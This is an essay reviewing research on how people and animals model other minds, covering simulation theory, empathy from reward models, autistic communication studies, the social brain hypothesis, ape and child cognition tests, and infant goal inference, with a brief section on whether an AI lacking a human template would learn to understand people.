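Theory-theory predicts that people will make mistakes wherever their theory is wrong. People have a faulty theory of motion, for example. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide, many draw a path that keeps curving. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues that people make similar mistakes about minds. In one experiment she describes, a child and an adult looked at two dishes, one with red and green beads and one with only yellow beads. An experimenter moved a bead from the red and green dish into a bag, out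 of view. The child knew that the bead was green, but the adult didn't. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red.

This answer is hard to explain by simulation. A child who simulated the adult successfully would say that the adult didn't know, and a child who failed to set aside their own knowledge would say green. None of the children said yellow, so they weren't guessing either. Saxe attributes the answer to the children's oversimplified theory that people who don't know something must get it wrong.

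Adults make comparable mistakes. In a study by Kruger and Gilovich, husbands and wives rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and predicted how their spouse would answer. They expected their spouses to claim more of the credit and less of the blame, but people claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones. Participants would have predicted this correctly if they had simulated their spouse using their own habits. They seem to have relied instead on a cynical belief about how other people think.

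Defenders of simulation can say that the process was sound but the inputs were wrong, as when someone forgets that Vicki hasn't seen the violin move. Saxe replies that these defenders would have to explain why the inputs were wrong in just these ways. They could say that people's beliefs about minds affect the inputs, but then simulation needs a theory of minds to work.

Most researchers now think people use some mixture of simulation and theory. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols treated these as mutually exclusive and as the only plausible proposals, but they later suggested that people simulate where their predictions are accurate and use other methods where they aren't. Saxe objects that accurate predictions don't have to come from simulation, because a rule of thumb about minds would also be right most of the time, or people would stop using it. Heal thinks we can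 simulate someone's reasoning, such as the step from wanting sushi to phoning the sushi restaurant, but need a theory to predict what a drug will do to them.

Saxe's argument is mainly about how people attribute beliefs, so it leaves more room for the idea that people understand goals by simulation. But she points out that two-year-olds can tell that another person wants something they don't want themselves, and that they take at least another year to understand that someone can believe something they don't. Children have desires and beliefs of their own throughout this period. If having a mind were enough to model someone else's, it is hard to see why understanding beliefs should take longer.

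### Recognising actions without the matching body

Simulation theory became more popular after neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Some neuroscientists proposed that we understand other people's actions by imitating them internally. People born without arms provide a test of this idea, because they have never made arm movements and apparently have no motor plans for them.

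In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared eight people born without typical upper limbs with 27 other adults. In one task, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, and the eight recognised these as efficiently as the other adults. In a harder task, participants saw only a few moving dots that marked the actor's joints. Here the eight were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions, relative to the other adults. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise actions by sight, and that covert imitation helps when the view is poor.

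*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports a similar result for faces. Some people born with facial paralysis recognised expressions efficiently, although they could not imitate them.

These studies are about recognising an action, which is easier than working out why someone is doing it. The participants also had human brains in every other respect, and may have compensated in ways that a very different mind could not. But the studies show that an observer who lacks part of the template can still learn, from watching, what it would have provided.

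### An AI with no human brain to borrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the idea of a template to AI in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with the wince that people feel on seeing someone drop a rock on their toe. Their guess at its history goes roughly like this:

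1. Our ancestors lived among rivals and allies, and did better if they could tell who was about to betray them.
2. Brains are very hard to predict, but each of these ancestors had a brain much like the ones they needed to predict.
3. They therefore evolved a way of pretending to be someone else, in which they took on the other's preferences and knowledge and let their own brain do the rest.
4. Evolution did not completely seal this pretence off from their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

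An AI can't take the shortcut of using its own mind as a model of people, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes, so it can't understand how stubbing one feels to a person by imagining stubbing its own. Nor can it predict what people will find funny by checking what it finds funny itself. It has to learn a model of people "from scratch", as something unlike itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this history is oversimplified. Saxe also disputes step 3, at least as a full account of how people understand beliefs. If the history is right, it supports reading (a), that evolution selected for the skill, and perhaps reading (b). It would also imply that a mind without the template has more to learn, which is a version of reading (c).

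The argument describes only one way to model other minds, so it doesn't show that a mind unable to use itself as a model would fail to learn the skill. Meteorologists can predict storms, for example, even though their minds are nothing like storms. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, writing in a footnote that a mind can gain the ability to model other minds in many ways. They also compare AI to a submarine, which moves through water without swimming. They think an AI will lack the wince people feel at someone else's pain, and the kindness that they believe grew out of it.

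If an AI can't use its own mind as a model of people, it has to learn about them from other evidence. This matters less when there is more evidence, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves.

### Whether caring comes with understanding

If feeling for others is a by-product of simulating them, it might appear in any mind with a suitable design, not only in descendants of social apes. Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, argues for something like this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023).

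Millidge argues that a brain builds a detailed model of the world but receives only simple reward signals, such as the taste of food, and can't sample every possible situation to find out how rewarding it is. It therefore learns a *reward model*, which estimates the reward in new situations from their similarity to old ones. An efficient model of the world will also represent "I am eating" and "she is eating" in overlapping ways, because keeping two separate copies of every concept would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. The reward model may then assign some reward to "she is eating" too, so that seeing her eat feels slightly good. Millidge regards this as the origin of empathy. On his account, empathy didn't have to evolve separately, though evolution could strengthen it towards children or suppress it towards enemies.

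He predicts from this that empathy comes in degrees, is stronger towards creatures more like oneself, and occurs in practically all mammals. He cites rats that won't pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that people learn to tell their own rewards from other people's, much as they learn to tell tofu from feta. The two foods look alike, but after one bite, someone who likes tofu won't keep liking feta because of the resemblance. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are also alike in some ways, but only the first means the speaker gets fed. Each time someone expects a reward from Ahmed's meal and doesn't get one, the error corrects their brain's reward model. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but thinks this would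 soon wear off. He concludes that since adults do feel for others, some evolved mechanism must protect the feeling from correction.

When Byrnes had raised this objection earlier, Millidge answered that people often do lose empathy with age and repeated exposure. Where they don't, he suggested, the brain may pass the signal to another process, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supplies a real reward or penalty. This concedes much of Byrnes's point, since he says evolution had to add just such a process. Another reader argued against the need for one: in a very social species, other people's well-being predicts one's own, so the carried-over reward would often be correct. Byrnes replied that people readily drop what they learned in childhood once their circumstances change. As a child he had learned that he mustn't drive, but he started driving without hesitation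 as soon as he was old enough.

Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument. Empathy may have started with the overlap, but a competent learner would eventually correct the mistake.

Millidge and Byrnes agree about understanding, however. Millidge says that the ability to model other minds should emerge in any world model with enough capacity and data, because knowing what people think and want is so useful for predicting what they do. He expects AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis, to understand people extremely well and feel nothing for them. Byrnes thinks that "empathetic simulation" happens by default, and disputes only the claim that kindness comes with it. One of Byrnes's readers gives an example of simulation without kindness from his own experience, saying that when he turns a strategy game around at the last minute, he imagines his opponent's dismay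 and chuckles.

### Do similar minds understand each other better?

If people use their own minds as a model, they should find it easier to understand people whose minds are like theirs. Several researchers have tested this with autistic and non-autistic adults. Autistic people do worse on average on many theory-of-mind tests, and psychologists have usually attributed this to a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012, Damian Milton instead proposed the *double empathy problem*, the hypothesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they experience the world differently. If he is right, two autistic people should understand each other much better.

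Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested this with a version of the party game Telephone. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher told the first person in each chain a surreal story about a bear, with 30 details to remember. That person retold it to the second, and so on down the chain. The researchers counted how many details each person passed on.

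| Type of chain | Average details passed on, out of 30 | Average share of what the first person passed on |
|---|---|---|
| All autistic | 12.96 | 64% |
| All non-autistic | 12.40 | 59% |
| Mixed | 8.92 | 52% |

The autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains did worse than both. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport with their neighbours. It looked as if autistic people communicate well with one another and communication suffers only between the two groups.

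The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. There were only three chains of each type, and the eight people in a chain are not eight independent tests, because nobody can pass on a detail they never heard. Much of the gap was also there from the start. All three mixed chains began with a non-autistic person, and Crompton and colleagues note that these first tellers passed on fewer details than those in other chains. They suggest that the tellers may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story for an autistic listener. Crompton and colleagues also write that the mixed chains lost details faster, but their own regression implies the opposite. In it, the mixed chains start about five and a half details behind the non-autistic ones, then lose about 1.6 details per person, compared with 2.2. That may be only because they had fewer details left to lose, and they still passed on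 a smaller share of what their first tellers gave them. But with only three first tellers in the mixed chains, chance could account for a lot of the difference between them and the other chains.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues then ran a much larger version, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of up to six. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. Half of the mixed chains now began with an autistic person. The researchers told about two thirds of the participants whether the others in their chain were autistic.

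This time the mixed chains did no worse. The results for the fictional story were about eight times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and those for the factual passage were about 125 times as likely. The autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, but nobody had predicted this difference and it was only just statistically significant.

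Compared with the non-autistic chains, rapport in the mixed chains was lower by about 36 points out of 500 for the person telling the story and 22 for the person listening. Rapport in the all-autistic chains was lower by nearly as much, 33 and 21 points, so being paired with someone similar doesn't explain the pattern. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, did find a benefit of similarity for autistic people. When groups of four built a tower, autistic participants reported less rapport in mixed groups, but non-autistic participants did not.

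The University of Edinburgh announced the larger study as confirming the earlier one, but it only partly does. The finding that autistic people pass on information to each other about as well as non-autistic people do has held up fairly well, but not the finding that mixed chains do worse, which is the one that bears on whether similarity helps. Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and background among their more varied participants may have hidden the effect, or that younger autistic people work harder at fitting in. Either could be true, but an effect so easily hidden can't be very large, at least in this task.

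*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found no disadvantage for mixed chains when people showed one another how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The sites, dates and numbers suggest that nearly the same people took part in both studies, so this result adds less evidence than one from a new group would.

Retelling a story is also an indirect test of understanding minds. A good storyteller has to judge what the listener has followed, but the story about the bear deliberately contained nothing inherently social, and retelling it presumably depends more on memory. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*. They asked 97 adults in Britain and Japan to act out interactions by moving two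 triangles on a touchscreen, and then to interpret one another's animations. Non-autistic British participants were worse at interpreting animations by autistic people, as an earlier study had found. Japanese participants showed no such difference. The British difference also appeared for animations that showed plain actions and no mental states, so it may have more to do with how people move than with how they think.

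The failure to replicate therefore removes the most direct evidence that similar minds communicate better, but it doesn't refute simulation theory. Autistic and non-autistic people have much the same senses, needs and language, so using their own minds as a model for each other may work well enough for passing on a story. Even a reliable effect would have been hard to interpret, because autistic people tend to know more about autism, and theory-theory also predicts that people best understand the kind of person they know best. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test observers who know a group well but don't resemble it, or the reverse.

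## Did evolution select for social understanding or for intelligence in general?

Yudkowsky and Soares's history, in which our ancestors had to work out who was about to betray them, is a recent version of an older idea. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why monkeys and apes can solve such difficult laboratory puzzles when life in the wild seems to demand much less ingenuity. He suggested that they need their intelligence to deal with one another. Animals in a group try to outmanoeuvre one another, so the problem each one faces changes with every move, as in chess.

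This supports reading (a), that evolution selected for the skill of understanding others, less than it seems to, because Humphrey wanted to explain success with puzzles that involve no companions. On his account, social life produced an intellect that also works on latches and levers. Even if he was right about the cause, the result may have been intelligence in general, with goal modelling as one of its uses.

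### Company or fruit

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so biologists assume that a species with a large brain benefits from it in some way. In 1992, the psychologist Robin Dunbar compared primate species to find out how. He divided the size of each species' neocortex, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory, by the size of the rest of its brain. Species with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, but they didn't eat more fruit. This became the main evidence for the *social brain hypothesis*, the idea that primates evolved large brains to cope with social life. Extending the trend to the human neocortex leads to the well-known prediction that people naturally live in groups of about 150, which is repeated in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*.

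The main rival to the social explanation is diet. Fruit is harder to find and eat than leaves because it grows in scattered patches, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared brain size with diet and with several measures of social life, including group size and mating system. Their sample had more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). After they allowed for body size and for how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size and the social measures didn't. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

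DeCasien started out convinced by the social brain hypothesis. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, a blog post about the research, DeCasien recalls finding two studies that were both presented as support for the hypothesis, even though one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other found them in species that live and mate in groups with several males and several females.

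Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), replied that diet and group size may not be rival causes. A species might evolve a large brain because finding fruit takes intelligence. Fruit might instead supply the energy for a large brain that the species needs for something else. Or a species that already has a large brain might use it to find fruit. Dunbar and Shultz favour the second possibility, arguing that predators force primates to live in groups, groups require large brains, and fruit supplies the energy.

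*Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (Hirsch, Kays and colleagues, 2024) tested the first possibility on an island in Panama, in a season when four species live mainly on the fruit of one kind of tree. The researchers mapped the trees with drones and tracked 42 animals with GPS collars. Two of the species were monkeys, and the other two were coatis and kinkajous, relatives of the raccoon with much smaller brains. The monkeys' routes were no more efficient than those of the other two species. Capuchin monkeys and coatis both travelled about 3.5 kilometres a day, but the capuchins spent 83 active minutes in the fruit trees and the coatis spent 138. These results count against the idea that fruit-eaters evolved large brains to plan better routes. They leave open whether large brains help animals reach food that is hard to get at, and they don't affect the idea that fruit supplies the energy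 a large brain needs.

Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) makes the newest case for the social brain hypothesis. In 31 pairs of species, the one with the larger brain for its body usually lived in larger groups, with a correlation of 0.61. Larger brains also went with more fruit in the diet. Dunbar's statistical analysis favoured a chain in which group size drives brain size, and brain size then drives body size. That fits the hypothesis, but the sample is much smaller than DeCasien's, and the correlation can't establish that larger groups came first.

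### What brain size can't show

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, explain why this kind of evidence is so weak. If species with large brains live in large groups, their brains may have grown for some other reason and then made large groups possible. The human case is even harder because the enormous growth of the human brain happened in a single lineage, and whatever enlarged the brains of monkeys may not have enlarged ours.

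Living in a large group takes some idea of what the others want, but it also takes a memory for individuals, enough self-control not to grab food from a stronger animal, and the ability to find food among competitors. A correlation between group size and brain size can't show which of these skills account for it. *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* (2007) makes a similar criticism of studies that match complex behaviour to parts of the brain with several functions.

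*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. Species with more varied diets did better, especially among primates, but the size of their social groups made no difference. This counts against the idea that group living selected for self-control, though self-control tests don't measure understanding of other minds.

Another way is to measure particular parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) compared two regions across 16 primate species: the frontal pole, which people use for thinking about thoughts, and a region that supports working memory. Both were larger in species that travel further each day and live at higher population densities. Density had more influence on the frontal pole, as we would expect if social life favoured thinking about minds.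 But the sizes of the two regions and the whole brain are almost perfectly correlated across species, at 0.99. Once the paper allowed for whole-brain size, neither travel nor density had a significant effect on the frontal pole.

Evidence from animals other than primates is mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the social brain hypothesis, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports the opposite for octopuses and their relatives. The measurements can also be unreliable. In *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) checked figures for more than 1,000 bird species and found that estimates of brain and body size differed substantially between datasets.

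*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates human evolution instead of relying on correlations. In the model, females divide their energy between growing their brains, reproductive tissue and the rest of their bodies. A larger brain can hold more skill, which helps a female get energy alone, with a partner or in competition with others. Simulated brains grow to human size when about 60 per cent of the challenges are ecological, 30 per cent involve cooperation and 10 per cent involve competition between groups. More cooperation produces smaller brains, because partners can rely on each other's skills.

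Surprisingly, larger brains evolve in González-Forero's model without direct selection for brain size, because the development that produces them also produces a greater number of mature egg follicles, which increases fertility. But the model assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on the follicles, which rules out direct selection for brain size. González-Forero also chose the mix of challenges to fit the known sizes of human brains and bodies. And the model has only one quantity for skill, so it can't distinguish skill at understanding rivals from skill at cracking nuts.

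### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

A more direct approach is to test the skills themselves. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The study tested the *cultural intelligence hypothesis* that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from other people. On this view, children use these skills to acquire most of what makes adults so capable, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

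The hypothesis predicts that children too young for school will be about as good as apes at dealing with objects, but much better at dealing with others. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by the same amount on both.

The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia, where people had fed and cared for them from an early age. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days, always with the same experimenter. Ten tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities, and six were social.

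| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
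| Understanding what someone tried and failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The last task is the closest to goal modelling. Participants watched an actor try and fail to do something, and had to show that they understood what the actor had intended. Someone watching the man at the cupboard does roughly the same. The children were right 85 per cent of the time. The apes may have done hardly better than chance, because guessing alone would have scored 33 or 50 per cent on some of the tasks. Sarah, Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, did far better with the banana films, but she was used to laboratory tests, and none of these apes had seen their tests before.

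Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved specialised social skills, and that their results don't support the idea that humans just have greater general intelligence. The overall figures fit that conclusion closely, but they depend heavily on two tasks.

The overall social score is the average of three scales, one of which has only one task. In its three trials, participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. This task accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. On the other five social tasks, children averaged 69 per cent and chimpanzees 50 per cent. The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, in which participants had one chance to use the tool. Without it, children led by 73 per cent to 68. With both tasks excluded, children still had a bigger lead on social tasks than on physical ones, but 19 points against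 5 is less impressive than the original 38 against 0.

Even these figures are hard to compare, because participants could score by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. When everyone gets some answers right by luck, the scores understate real differences in ability.

The results also suggest another explanation. Children beat chimpanzees by 24 points at finding a reward from its noise, almost as much as the 26 points on failed attempts. Both tasks involve an unseen cause, either a hidden object or an intention. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human ability may be understanding unseen causes of any kind, including other people's minds. If so, goal modelling would be part of a broader skill rather than having its own mechanisms, as in reading (b). The researchers suggest that even this broader skill may have evolved first for understanding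 minds and only later spread to objects. That is possible, but their results don't favour that order over the reverse.

### Were the tests fair to apes?

The primatologist Frans de Waal and his colleagues objected that the children were dealing with their own species and the apes weren't. A chimpanzee might be good at understanding other chimpanzees and still have trouble with human faces and gestures. The children also had a parent with them.

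Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They cited earlier studies with the same tasks, which gave no evidence that apes do better when they interact with another ape instead of a human. They also tested how participants reacted to unfamiliar people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness was unrelated to social scores in any species, so nerves don't explain the gap. The apes could also evidently deal with a human when they wanted something from her, since all three species did equally well, at 72 to 74 per cent, when they had to gesture to the experimenter to get a hidden reward.

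But an animal can be at ease with people without finding them easy to understand. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and that humans have in a sense bred dogs to live in human cultures. They use this to support choosing tasks that matter in human culture. It supports de Waal at least as well, because it suggests that the social tasks measure how well an animal is adapted to humans rather than how well it understands minds in general. De Waal's objection seems strong enough to cast doubt on the exact size of the gap, but probably not on its existence.

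The uneven pattern of results could also come from differences in practice. The children had been talking for about a year and had spent their lives among people who pointed things out and explained them. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had had much more practice at climbing, handling food and using tools. The study therefore can't separate what the children inherited from what they had learned.

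Researchers also dispute whether the battery measures two kinds of ability at all. If it does, a chimpanzee that does well on one social task should tend to do well on the others. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman, in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence* (2019), tested this with results from 86 other chimpanzees that had taken a modified version of the battery twice, on average about two and a half years apart. A model with one physical factor and one social factor fitted poorly, and a model with only a general factor fitted worse. The best model had a general factor and narrower factors for spatial tasks and for communication.

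Even that model fitted less well when the same animals retook the tests, and it didn't generalize to Herrmann's 106 chimpanzees. This is partly because the tasks are short and the scores unstable. For a typical task, the correlation between a chimpanzee's first score and its score two years later was only 0.24. For young children on a standard intelligence test, the correlation is 0.78, although they retook it after three weeks.

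This is a serious problem for working out how a chimpanzee's abilities fit together. It affects the comparison between species less, because random errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in an average over 106 animals. It also doesn't show that goal modelling belongs with the general factor, because the version of the battery that Kaufman and colleagues used left out the task about failed attempts.

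### General intelligence in other primates

Other evidence for general ability comes from comparing species. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) collected published reports on 62 primate species and counted how often each species invented new behaviour, used tools, extracted food from hard-to-reach places, learned from others and deceived its companions. Species that often did one of these things tended to do the others often too, and a single factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

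Deception correlated with the other items on the list. This is the most interesting of the correlations, because misleading a companion seems to require some idea of what the companion knows or wants. If social understanding had evolved separately, we might expect some primates to be excellent deceivers but poor tool users, or the reverse.

One limitation of the method is that a few gifted species can produce much of the pattern. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) supply 96 per cent of recorded tool use in primates. Published reports also depend on what researchers happen to notice. Very few describe marmosets and their relatives imitating one another, for example, but careful experiments have shown that they can. And a factor that separates species isn't the same as *g*, which summarises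 differences among individuals of one species. Evolution could have improved several separate mechanisms in the same lineages because those lineages had the energy to support larger brains.

There is also some evidence of *g* within a species. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) studied chimpanzees that had taken the modified battery and whose family relationships were known. Genetic differences accounted for about half the variation in overall scores. Natural selection could therefore act on this variation if a higher overall score helps a chimpanzee survive or breed. This doesn't establish that selection favoured general ability, since it can act just as easily on narrower skills if those are heritable.

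Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed such studies and concluded that general intelligence is probably widespread among animals. Their explanation, like Herrmann's, is called the "cultural intelligence" hypothesis. They propose that an animal that can watch skilled companions learns more for the same effort, so the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks sooner. Selection then improves learning as a whole, and the animal also becomes better at solving problems alone. On this account, general intelligence evolved through social life, much as Humphrey thought. This is almost the opposite of Herrmann's conclusion that evolution produced specialised social skills.

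Sumatran orangutans are fairly sociable in the wild, while their close relatives in Borneo are more solitary. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems, more cautious, and better at restraining themselves. Burkart's version predicts this result, but with only two species, any other difference between their histories could be responsible.

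*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises an objection to theories of this kind. Living in a group is so hard on primates that a chance to pick up information hardly seems enough to justify it. How well a female baboon forages at about the age of weaning predicts her lifetime breeding success, and by that age she has had little time to learn from the group. Octopuses are a problem for any theory that intelligence requires social life. Most live alone and die young, with almost no opportunity to learn from others, but they use tools, play and recognise individual people. Social life may be one way for evolution to produce intelligence, but it can't be the only one.

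### What bonobos can do, and how old the skill may be

The evidence that apes understand what others want and know has improved since Heyes reviewed it in 1998. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye (2025) tested three bonobos with a human partner who would give them a hidden treat if he could find it. Sometimes he saw where the treat went, and sometimes a barrier blocked his view. The bonobos pointed to the hiding place more often, and sooner, when he hadn't seen it.

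This looks like communication that takes account of a partner's ignorance, which Premack and Woodruff had tried and failed to test with Sarah. A more modest explanation is that the bonobos had learned from years among humans that people respond to pointing when something has blocked their view. Either way, the experiment is mainly about knowledge, because the partner's goal was the same in every trial, as Sally's is in the false-belief task. But if Premack and Woodruff were right that understanding motives comes before understanding knowledge, an ape that tracks what its partner knows should have some grasp of what he wants.

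One of the three bonobos was Kanzi, who had learned when he was young to communicate with people through printed symbols. Amalia Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether he could follow a game of pretend. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. In about two thirds of the trials, he chose the cup that should still have had juice in it. When he could choose between real juice and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he wasn't simply fooled into thinking the pretend juice was real.

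To understand that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, a child has to keep track of an unreal situation without confusing it with the real one. Kanzi apparently did something similar with the pretend juice, although pretence isn't goal modelling either. Very few bonobos have had an upbringing like his, so it's hard to say how far this applies to others.

Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos share an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago. If bonobos and humans both keep track of what others know and want, this ancestor most likely did too, at least in a simple form. The basic skill would then have evolved long before language, and human evolution would only have extended it. Herrmann and colleagues similarly suggest that the special human skills grew out of an older primate understanding of intentions and perceptions. That fits the broad version of reading (a), in which people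 inherited the skill from a long line of social animals.

But shared ancestry shows only how old the skill is, not whether selection favoured the skill itself or a general ability that made it possible. The skill also doesn't have to come from primate ancestors. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens are comparable to great apes on both kinds of task. The common ancestor of ravens and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, so they presumably reached this level separately.

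If selection had favoured social understanding in particular, the more sociable apes should be better at it. Herrmann's results offer a rough test, because chimpanzees live in large, quarrelsome communities and her orangutans belonged to the more solitary Bornean species. The chimpanzees did clearly better on the physical tasks, but the two species did not differ significantly on any of the six social ones. The apes' low social scores may have hidden a real difference, and all of them had grown up in human care. Still, this pattern is the reverse of what we would expect under reading (a).

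## Is the skill inherited, or does each child learn it from other people?

Herrmann and colleagues' comparison of children with apes didn't show how much of the children's social skill was inherited and how much was learned. To separate the two, psychologists often study babies a few months old, who have had much less time to learn. The answer matters for reading (b), that the skill has mechanisms of its own. Natural selection may have favoured people who understood their neighbours, but if each child develops that understanding through general learning and help from adults, it needn't have its own mechanisms.

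### What babies expect of a reaching hand

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers show them the same scene until they lose interest, then change something and time how long they look. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method to find out what babies notice when somebody reaches for a toy. An actor repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the actor reached either left again, now for the ball, or right for the bear. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though her arm moved as before. Apparently they had noticed which toy she wanted. Nine-month-olds who saw a rod touch the toy instead of a hand didn't respond this way.

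Three years earlier, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues had tested whether babies expect others to act efficiently. One-year-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. The babies looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Babies who had watched it jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference.

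The one-year-olds seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest path open to it. Inverse planning requires some such assumption about how goals lead to actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no one can infer it from behaviour alone. If one-year-olds already make this assumption, even about a circle, nobody has to explain it to them.

Infants might still learn to recognise goals from their own actions. In Woodward's test, three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things, look equally long whether a hand reaches for the same toy as before or a new one. But if researchers first let them pick up toys with Velcro-covered "sticky mittens", they look longer at the reach for the new toy, much as six-month-olds do. *The sticky mittens paradigm* adds that six-month-olds who reach well are better at predicting where somebody else's hand is going, though most evidence of this sort is only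 correlational. Learning from their own actions would fit simulation theory, since babies would be using their own reaching as a model for other people's.

Liu and Almeida (2022) point out in *Knowing before doing* that other three-month-olds pass similar tests without mittens. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed babies of this age a person reaching over a barrier to touch a ball, which lit up and made a sound. Once the barrier was gone, the babies expected her to reach straight for the ball. They did not expect this if her hand had stopped short and the ball had lit up by itself. Apparently, they needed a sign that the reach achieved something. The mittens may help for the same reason, by showing babies that touching a toy makes it move.

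*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) suggests that three-month-olds fail Woodward's test because it is ambiguous. An actor who always takes the bear on the left may want the bear or whatever is on the left. Older babies assume that people reach for particular objects, but three-month-olds may have no expectation either way.

To check this, Woo and colleagues repeated the test with toys that changed colour when touched. Twenty babies looked for an average of 22 seconds at each kind of reach. Other babies saw clearer evidence of the actor's goal, because she either took the same toy wherever it was or reached to the same place whatever was there. These babies learned whether her goal was the toy or the place. Babies drew no such conclusion when the actor's arm moved only passively. In terms of inverse planning, babies already treated reaching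 as aimed at something but had no strong prior about what, and experience seems to supply that prior.

A weakness of this evidence is that it depends on interpreting how long babies look. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, note that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference. A baby may also just be looking at something that is visually new. To address this worry, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, analysed 76 sets of results and found that visual and conceptual novelty each affect looking independently. So visual novelty alone can't explain how long babies look, though it could still explain the result of a particular experiment.

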